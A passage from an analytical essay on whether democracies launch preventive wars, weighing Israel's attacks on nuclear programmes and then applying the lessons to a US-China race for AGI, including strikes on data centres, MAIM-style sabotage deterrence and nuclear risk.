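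This defence isn't circular, because V-Dem lowered the two countries' ratings over courts, legislatures and civil liberties, not over wars. It also fits Schweller's explanation. Nord and colleagues find that legislative constraints on the American president fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest level in over a century, and Trump went to war without Congress the following February.

But the boundary between the categories is arbitrary, as four of V-Dem's five principal investigators write in a commentary printed with the report. Liberal democracies have also used preventive force. Israel was classed as a liberal democracy when it bombed the reactors in 1981 and 2007, and so was the United States when it invaded Iraq.

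The same standard must also apply to the cases of restraint. France did not let women vote in 1936. Nord and colleagues rate American democracy in 2025 at its 1965 level, when the South was only beginning to let most Black citizens vote, so the United States under Truman and Eisenhower presumably scored no higher. If Israel in 1956 was not democratic enough to count against the claim, then neither France in 1936 nor the United States in 1950 was democratic enough to count in its favour. Those two are among the main cases in which a democratic great power is supposed to have held back.

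### Palestinians and Arab citizens

V-Dem scores Israel separately from the West Bank and Gaza, and places both territories in the bottom third of its ranking. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, also scores them separately. The Jerusalem Post's *Forget BDS, losing its liberal democracy is real threat against Israel* gives its 2018 scores out of 100 as 79 for Israel, 28 for the West Bank and 12 for Gaza. Leaving out people whom Israel rules raises Israel's score.

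The Forward defends the narrower test of whether a dominant group extends democracy to *citizens* of other ethnic groups. Even if that test is inadequate for judging Israel, it can be used here, because Schweller's explanation concerns whether voters restrain the leaders they elect, and Britain and France in his Rhineland case ruled huge colonial populations that had no vote.

Arab citizens are a harder problem for this test, because they vote but have little say over war. Mapes cites a 2010 survey in which 86% of respondents thought a Jewish majority should make the state's critical decisions, and 62% thought Arab citizens' views on foreign affairs and security should not count while the conflict with the Palestinians lasted. Most Arab citizens opposed the June 2025 attack on Iran, so a political system that gave their views equal weight might have restrained its leaders somewhat more. It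 probably would not have stopped the attack, because most of the population supported it.

Israel was therefore a flawed democracy throughout, and more flawed at some times than at others. But its governments could lose power in competitive elections, which is enough to test whether voters restrain their leaders.

### Whether Israel is too unusual

Israel is small, has been at war or close to it since 1948, and has at times spent a very large share of its budget on defence. Perhaps its record shows how besieged states behave and is weak evidence about democracies.

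The absolute claim, that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, covers besieged democracies too, so this objection doesn't help it. The objection matters more for the probabilistic claim, because one country's habits should not stand for those of all democracies. If we leave Israel out of the list of eight campaigns against nuclear programmes, other democracies still carried out four of the remaining six, including both of those outside open war. However, the United States led three of those four, and it is an unusual democracy in its own way.

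It also isn't obvious whether Israel's peculiarities should make it more or less likely to wage preventive war. A small country within range of enemy bombers has more to gain from striking first. But Israel relies on conscripts and reservists, so a ground war directly affects most Jewish families. Schweller's reasoning about the burdens of war implies that Israeli voters should be more cautious than most.

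Caverley (2011), in *Becoming a Normal Democracy*, argues that a democracy becomes less careful in this way when it replaces soldiers with expensive weapons. A few rich people pull the average income above what most voters earn, so the rich bear much of the cost of a war funded by taxes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war costs 10 per citizen on average and brings each citizen a benefit worth 8. The country loses overall. But a median-income voter who earns 70% of the average and pays for the war through a flat tax contributes only 7, so she gains 1. If the same war needed conscripts and every family ran an equal risk, her share of the burden would be the full 10 and she would oppose it. Caverley calls the voter's incentive to support the tax-funded war moral hazard, the economists' term for insured people's tendency to take more risks.

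In this account, Israel had become a more normal democracy by 2011, with less severe threats, a more liberal and more unequal society, and a more professional army. Schweller might expect such a country to become more restrained, but Caverley expects it to become more willing to fight wars of choice. Caverley finds support in the 2006 war against Hezbollah, when civilian leaders announced ambitious aims but relied on firepower and were reluctant to commit the ground troops those aims required, even though they understood the trade-off. That war followed a Hezbollah raid and was not preventive, so it is only indirect evidence here. Still, if the theory is right, Israel's air attacks on reactors and on Iran are the kind of war that a wealthy, well-armed democracy finds easiest to support.

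Other democracies are heavily armed too. Caverley notes in *Democratic Militarism* that the United States alone accounted for 40% of the world's defence spending in the early 2010s, and that seven of the ten states with aircraft carriers were democracies. Israel remains unusual in how much its military demands of families, because years of service are a much heavier burden on most families than an aircraft carrier is. But scholars can still compare it with other countries, as Katz (2017) does by studying its invasion of Lebanon alongside the French war in Indochina, the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and Britain's war for the Falklands.

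Israel's size is a good reason not to generalise from it to great powers. Besides being weaker militarily, Israel has relied on patrons, and fear of losing a patron's support held it back several times. A great power has no patron, so it would lack one of the restraints that seem to have mattered most for Israel.

### What is left after the exclusions

Each way of excluding a case has some justification, but together they can leave no case that could count against the claim. The war threshold removes the raids of 1981 and 2007 and probably the attack of June 2025. A rule against mixed motives removes the wars of 1956, 1967, 1982, 2003 and 2026. These two rules cover every attack in the table, without any further rule about weak targets, great powers or liberal democracy.

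Geis and Wagner criticise a similar habit in the wider research on democracy and peace, where scholars have tended to treat violence by democracies as an "undemocratic contaminant" or as a relic of the time before a country became democratic. Geis and Wagner want researchers to study it as something democracies themselves do.

We could instead set the criteria before looking at the cases, requiring competitive elections, a feared power shift as the primary cause, and enough deaths to pass the war threshold. By those criteria, the Sinai Campaign counts as a preventive war by a democracy, though narrowly, and Israel's part in the 2026 war probably does too.

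### The three versions of the claim

The absolute claim is very probably false, because it holds only if none of the candidates was a genuine preventive war. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of being one is 70% for 1956, 50% for 2026 and 40% for Iraq in 2003. If these doubts were independent, the chance that none of the three qualifies would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9%. The chance should be somewhat higher because the doubts are linked, since someone who is very strict about motive will reject all three. But applying the same standard to dictatorships would exclude most of their wars too, and so remove Schweller's contrast between them and democracies.

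The great-power claim survives, mainly because it has rarely been tested. None of these cases shows a democratic great power starting a preventive war against a rival of comparable strength. Schweller's list of preventive wars by great powers, as Silverstone quotes it, runs from Sparta's war with Athens to Nazi Germany's attack on the Soviet Union, but for most of those centuries there were no democratic great powers that could have started such a war. The relevant evidence is mostly Britain and France in the 1930s and the United States in the early Cold War, and all three had strategic reasons to wait.

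The probabilistic claim remains open because it is about rates, and Israel's record contains no comparison with other kinds of state. Even Israel's own rate depends on what is counted. Its leaders feared an Iranian bomb throughout the sixteen years from 2010 to 2025 and attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in one of them, or about 6% of the years. If rivalries are counted instead of years, the rate is one out of one. Neither rate is informative without a rate for dictatorships counted the same way.

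Researchers studying whether democracies fight one another had a similar problem, because wars are rare. According to Geis and Wagner, those researchers turned to "militarized interstate disputes", which include threats and displays of force, and asked whether pairs of democracies have fewer disputes rather than whether they never fight. Counting actions short of war would also let reactor raids serve as evidence on preventive war. Including the raids might well weaken the probabilistic claim that democracies are less likely to wage preventive war, but we can't know without also counting decisions not to attack.

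Until someone does that work, the case for the probabilistic claim rests mainly on the reasons voters have to restrain their leaders. Those reasons are plausible, but the restraint in Israel's record came mostly from ministers, officers and allies.

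## What follows for a democracy facing a rival's AGI effort

Some analysts ask whether a government would attack a rival to stop it from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. The first state to build AGI might grow richer and militarily stronger faster than its rivals could respond, and they might fear this as Israel feared an Iraqi or Iranian bomb. Most of these analysts write about the United States and China. Both countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States is a democracy, so an American attack that led to war with China would test the great-power claim in a way that no Israeli case can.

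### When AGI would create a preventive motive

The most systematic framework comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who developed it at the research organisation RAND. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists its four variables:

1. The kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
2. How well different preventive strategies would work
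3. What those strategies would cost
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which a stronger rival makes excessive demands

The risk of preventive war is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to build AGI to keep its lead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, rivals have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

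Burdette and Demelash think the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding but replaces "preventive war" with "preventive attacks", a broader term that includes limited strikes.

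Israel's record fits the finding about monopolies. Israel had assembled nuclear devices by 1967, so its later attacks on Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian reactors and enrichment plants protected a regional monopoly. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly to protect from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union.

All of this depends on what leaders believe about AI, which creates a dilemma for anyone advising them. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes that officials who learn how powerful AI may become could be more willing to use force over it. But he also thinks most people would call it crazy not to tell them.

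### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states use the threat of preventive action to deter one another. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. As Mazarr describes it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would face sabotage by its rivals. They might secretly spoil a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or physically damage the infrastructure behind it. If every state expected this, none would make the bid.

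The proposal is mainly about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. It suggests that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and that a country that lost control of it would threaten everyone's survival. On either assumption, rivals would act before the AI became a weapon. But an attack motivated only by fear of a runaway system wouldn't be preventive in Levy's sense, because the attacker wouldn't be worried about another state's power.

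Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr has since restated their main objections. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone strikes has little reason to stop. Each side would also watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war.

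Mazarr also thinks the Cold War analogy is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could hope to destroy the other's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be able to strike first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that they are partly describing an existing situation. If rivals will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, a threat that everyone understands may be safer than a surprise. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives this some support. It models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. That result assumes the game is played once, but governments that expect to deal with each other for decades have more reason to hold back, if they can tell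 who sabotaged whom.

Israel's experience suggests another problem with MAIM, which is that a threat of preventive attack can lead a state to hide a programme instead of giving it up. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Syria had reason to expect the same treatment, but it built a reactor anyway and hid it in the desert. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how other governments would react.

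### Whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem underlies much of the theory of preventive war, doubts that AGI would produce a power shift worth fighting over. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

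Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state without AGI could still destroy some of an attacker's cities. To remove that danger, the state with AGI would have to find and disable every nuclear weapon, or intercept them all, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Invading it would therefore remain extremely dangerous, even for a country with swarms of AI-controlled drones. Fearon concludes that the chance of gaining a decisive military advantage by reaching AGI first is too small to justify preemptive attacks or an intensive arms race.

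He also objects to assuming that AGI could do anything physics allows. If it could, there would be no defence against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere. Racing to build it would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

Fearon's argument is strongest against fears of conquest. A country could keep its nuclear deterrent and still lose markets, allies and influence to a rival with AGI, and governments have gone to war when their survival was not at stake. But such losses would probably come more slowly, and they are harder to present to a cabinet as a reason to risk nuclear war.

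Leaders may not share his confidence. Mueller's chapter in the same volume distinguishes what AGI can do from what decision-makers believe it can do, and stability depends on what they believe. A government may attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Sarah Kreps, who also co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, thinks the danger lies mainly in the period before AGI arrives, when states will not know what their rivals have or intend and may assume the worst. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when each superpower was very unsure about the other. She thinks fast progress that others could observe might be safer than slow progress in secret, and that AGI itself might help leaders forecast how a rival would interpret their moves.

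Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. In 2025 Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period will be short, but governments will have less time to build the transparency Kreps wants.

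Another difficulty with Kreps's argument is that a preventive war can start between states that understand each other perfectly, as Fearon showed in 1995. Clear information would prevent attacks based on mistakes, but if China could observe American progress in detail, it might only become surer that it was falling behind.

### Resilience as an alternative to threats

Mueller describes three broad ways a state can avert an attack on its AI programme. It can harden or hide its facilities so that an attack is likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival reassurance and benefits such as shared technology. Threatening retaliation is the least reliable of the three against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

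Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the first approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, and to prepare defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They drew on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

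In Schweller's model, this is internal balancing, the response he expects from a democracy facing an authoritarian challenger. It makes a setback in AI less likely to become a defeat, which weakens the motive for either the United States or China to launch a preventive attack.

The events of 1956 give some reason for caution. French arms made Israel safer, but they also improved its chances in an attack, and Israel attacked Egypt that year. If the United States hardened its data centres, China might not be able to tell whether it was doing so for defence or to prepare for starting a war.

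### The Stokes proposal and the attacks in the Gulf

The analyst Jacob Stokes has gone furthest in asking Washington to consider attacking first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), his report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. According to the South China Morning Post, quoted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, the extreme measures Stokes wants the government to prepare for include state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He said agencies such as the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

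Stokes is calling for preparation but has not recommended an attack. The newspaper reported that this preparation would cover strikes before China had AGI, and that he said agencies must consider the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, told the paper that bombing data centres over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness".

Much of the CNAS report also weakens the case for striking. It says that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength, and might not always succeed. It describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing, but not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

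Data centres have already been attacked in war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Iran’s revenge*. Kahn (2026) describes drone or missile strikes on three facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, with outages that affected banking and payments. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* instead attributes the damage in Bahrain to a nearby explosion. It cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one that runs very large data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later threatened American technology companies across the region, and Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes a further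 reported strike a day later.

Iran attacked American data centres in retaliation, not to stop anyone from building AGI, and the outages hit ordinary commercial services. The attacks show that a state much weaker than the United States can damage American data centres, at least those near its own borders. They are very weak evidence about whether such a state would do so to prevent a power shift.

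### A nuclear-armed near-equal

As far as outsiders know, no state has attacked another to stop it from building AGI, so any lesson from the Israeli and American cases is an inference. The most important difference from the Israeli cases is that China could destroy American cities, while no country that Israel attacked could destroy Israeli ones.

Israel and the United States usually refrained from attacking enemies that could retaliate forcefully, including North Korea, which was far weaker than China is now. Judging by this record, an open American attack on the Chinese mainland is unlikely, and the risk of retaliation is enough to explain why, whether or not the United States is a democracy.

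The two-period illustration gives an idea of how much nuclear weapons matter. Its patient leader gained 0.335 by attacking, on a scale where everything in dispute in one period is worth 1. Suppose the attack might also lead to a nuclear war, with a loss of 10 on the same scale. The leader then attacks only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 3%, even with a four-in-five chance of winning a conventional war.

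That calculation assumes the leader can survive falling behind. Burdette and Demelash worry about leaders who think AGI would leave them "at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction". Such leaders might attack if they believed they could avoid a general war. They would take that risk because of their estimate of what AGI can do, which Fearon disputes.

### No reactor to watch

A reactor's expected start-up gives an attacker a deadline, as Al Kibar's did for Olmert. Inspectors could report how much enriched uranium Iran had to the nearest tenth of a kilogram.

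AI progress is much harder to measure from outside. Kreps points out that it consists largely of data, private code and work done on private computing clusters. CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable", and Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Brundage thinks governments can roughly estimate a rival's computing power. But they can't easily see who controls it, what it is being used for, or how efficient the rival's methods are.

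Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Perry World House volume, add that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Israel and the United States disagreed about Iran in 2025 despite years of inspections, and neither would have comparable inspections of Chinese AI. Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden programmes implies that some attacks under such uncertainty would hit states that were not doing what the attacker feared.

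The lack of a clear threshold could help keep the peace, because a cautious official can always say that it is too early to act. But in 1956 and 2025 Israel attacked when new allies or a weakened enemy gave it an opportunity, not when its rival reached a threshold. If those cases are a guide, the danger may come when one country has a temporary military advantage over its rival, perhaps a new way into the rival's computer networks, whether or not the rival has just made a breakthrough.

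Governments could also create a threshold by agreement. Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, with penalties that rise from trade restrictions to a threat of force by a coalition in extreme cases. He argues that this differs from preemptive attack because countries would know the rules in advance. Much depends on where governments set the threshold. Iran, for example, could enrich uranium close to weapons grade and still deny breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

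### How long the damage would last

Bombing set Iraq back because Iraq could not easily replace its French reactor. A trained AI model is a file, so a copy stored elsewhere would survive the bombing of the building where it was trained. Bombing buildings also leaves engineers with their knowledge, which is why Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. China's AI researchers work in universities and companies across a huge country, so a similar campaign would have to be far larger and would kill many people who had nothing to do with weapons.

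Computing power is the most promising target because chips are expensive and China can't copy them as it can copy software. But a rapidly growing industry replaces its losses quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's computing power doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it, but new chips keep arriving on schedule. A year later, the country would have 10% more computing power than it had just before the attack.

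| Computing power needed, relative to today | Date without an attack | Date after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | now | 11 months | 11 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Four times as much | 24 months | 28 months | about 4 months |
| Eight times as much | 36 months | 38 months | about 2 months |

Destroying a rival's chips causes a shorter delay when AGI is further away, because today's chips will be a smaller share of the total by the time it arrives. An attacker therefore gains the most time by waiting until the rival is close to AGI, which is also when an attack is most likely to come too late. Destroying the factories that make the chips would cause a much longer delay, but it would spread the war to more targets and, if the chips were made abroad, to more countries.

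Amazon's experience in the Gulf also suggests that dispersing data centers limits the damage from strikes. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026), the company expected a "prolonged" recovery at the damaged sites. After a later disruption in Bahrain, it helped customers move their services to other regions. A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's website, but a country with spare sites could still resume it.

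By the most pessimistic American estimates, the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months, and the next war began eight months later. If an attack delayed China's AGI effort only briefly, Washington would again have to choose between accepting the power shift and attacking, and the target would be a nuclear power it had already attacked.

A state that falls behind in AGI may be able to steal its rival's software, an option that reactors did not offer. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China gets there first. Theft would restore the balance without destroying anything. It would also make a monopoly hard to keep, which weakens one of the conditions under which Burdette and Demelash think attacks are most likely. But a government with a short-lived monopoly might use force before it lost its lead.

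### Sabotage without asking anyone

Schweller's explanation depends on voters or legislators knowing about an attack in time to object. Cyber sabotage can happen without their ever learning of it. In 1979 an explosion in France delayed Iraq's Osirak reactor by two years, and nobody has proved who caused it. A sabotaged training run might look like an ordinary technical failure.

The cases give little reason to expect that a president would ask Congress before ordering something like this. Trump bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026 without asking Congress, though both attacks were much more visible than this would be. Officials who feel short of time may want even less consultation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes RAND exercises on how Washington should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to reach it a lasting edge favoured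 more aggressive action, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's usual processes.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would itself undermine liberal democracy. If they are right, the institutions supposed to restrain a preventive attack would weaken as the motive for one grew.

Some restraint would remain, because American officials might object to an order, as Israel's army and Mossad chiefs did in 2010. But they would have less reason to object to sabotage, because it seems unlikely to start a war. Sabotage may also encourage careless attacks. In the simple version of the hidden-programme model, reducing the cost of an attack from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the share of attacks that hit an innocent target from 60% to 96%, because the attacker acts on much weaker evidence.

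Sabotage might be safer than bombing. It is much less safe if governments use it often, because the victim must decide each time whether to tolerate it, and a victim that discovers one operation may suspect that other failures were also attacks.

### Whether voters would accept the forecast

A bombing campaign could not stay secret, so leaders would eventually have to defend it to the public. American opinion before the invasion of Iraq suggests this would be difficult. In January 2003 most Americans favoured force if inspectors found hidden weapons, but not if the inspectors found none and could not rule them out. The case against a Chinese AI programme would probably resemble the second situation. Leaders would be asking voters to believe that software with many peaceful uses would soon give China a decisive advantage, and that losing a great deal now was better than facing that advantage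 later.

The expected losses would also be far greater than in Iraq. Americans turned against the 2026 war with Iran after it had raised fuel prices and killed a small number of their soldiers. In 1954 most Americans opposed attacking the Soviet Union to exploit their country's nuclear lead. Survey experiments suggest that China's being an autocracy would raise support for a strike somewhat, but not enough to outweigh the danger of such large losses.

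Public resistance might weaken after a shock like the attacks of September 2001. Mazarr expects a series of alarming AI incidents, such as attempts to make a lethal pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and thinks that few of the deliberate ones would come from great powers. But most supporters of the Iraq war wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a part in the September attacks. After an AI disaster, a president who wanted to strike China might only need to persuade people that China was somehow responsible.

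### When the democracy is the target

The United States has led in AI, so China may have more reason to fear being left behind. In Schweller's model, authoritarian governments rather than democracies tend to choose preventive war when a rival overtakes them.

So far there is little sign that Beijing sees its position this way. Mazarr says that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Those views could change quickly if a model did something that frightened the people who hold them.

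Autocracies have considered this kind of attack on a democracy before. Egypt probably came close to bombing Israel's Dimona reactor in May 1967. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, although it was the weaker country. Its leaders thought their other options were bad, so a Chinese government that felt cornered might also accept poor odds.

American openness could both lower and raise the risk of a Chinese attack. IAPS doubts that American AI projects are secure enough to keep China from following their technical progress. If IAPS is right, China would be less likely to attack because of a false alarm, and it could try to copy American advances instead. But Chinese planners can also read Stokes's proposal, and a public debate about bombing their data centres gives them a reason to hide their programme or consider striking first.

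Mazarr proposes that each country formally promise not to attack the other's AI progress, but admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. The two governments could build on their leaders' May 2026 meeting in Beijing, where the leaders discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

Promises not to attack would not solve the commitment problem, because China's deeper fear would be what the United States might do once it had AGI. No president can guarantee how a successor will use it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the next American president withdrew from the agreement three years later. Elections may keep a leader from starting a preventive war, but they can also make a democracy's promises less convincing to a rival considering one.
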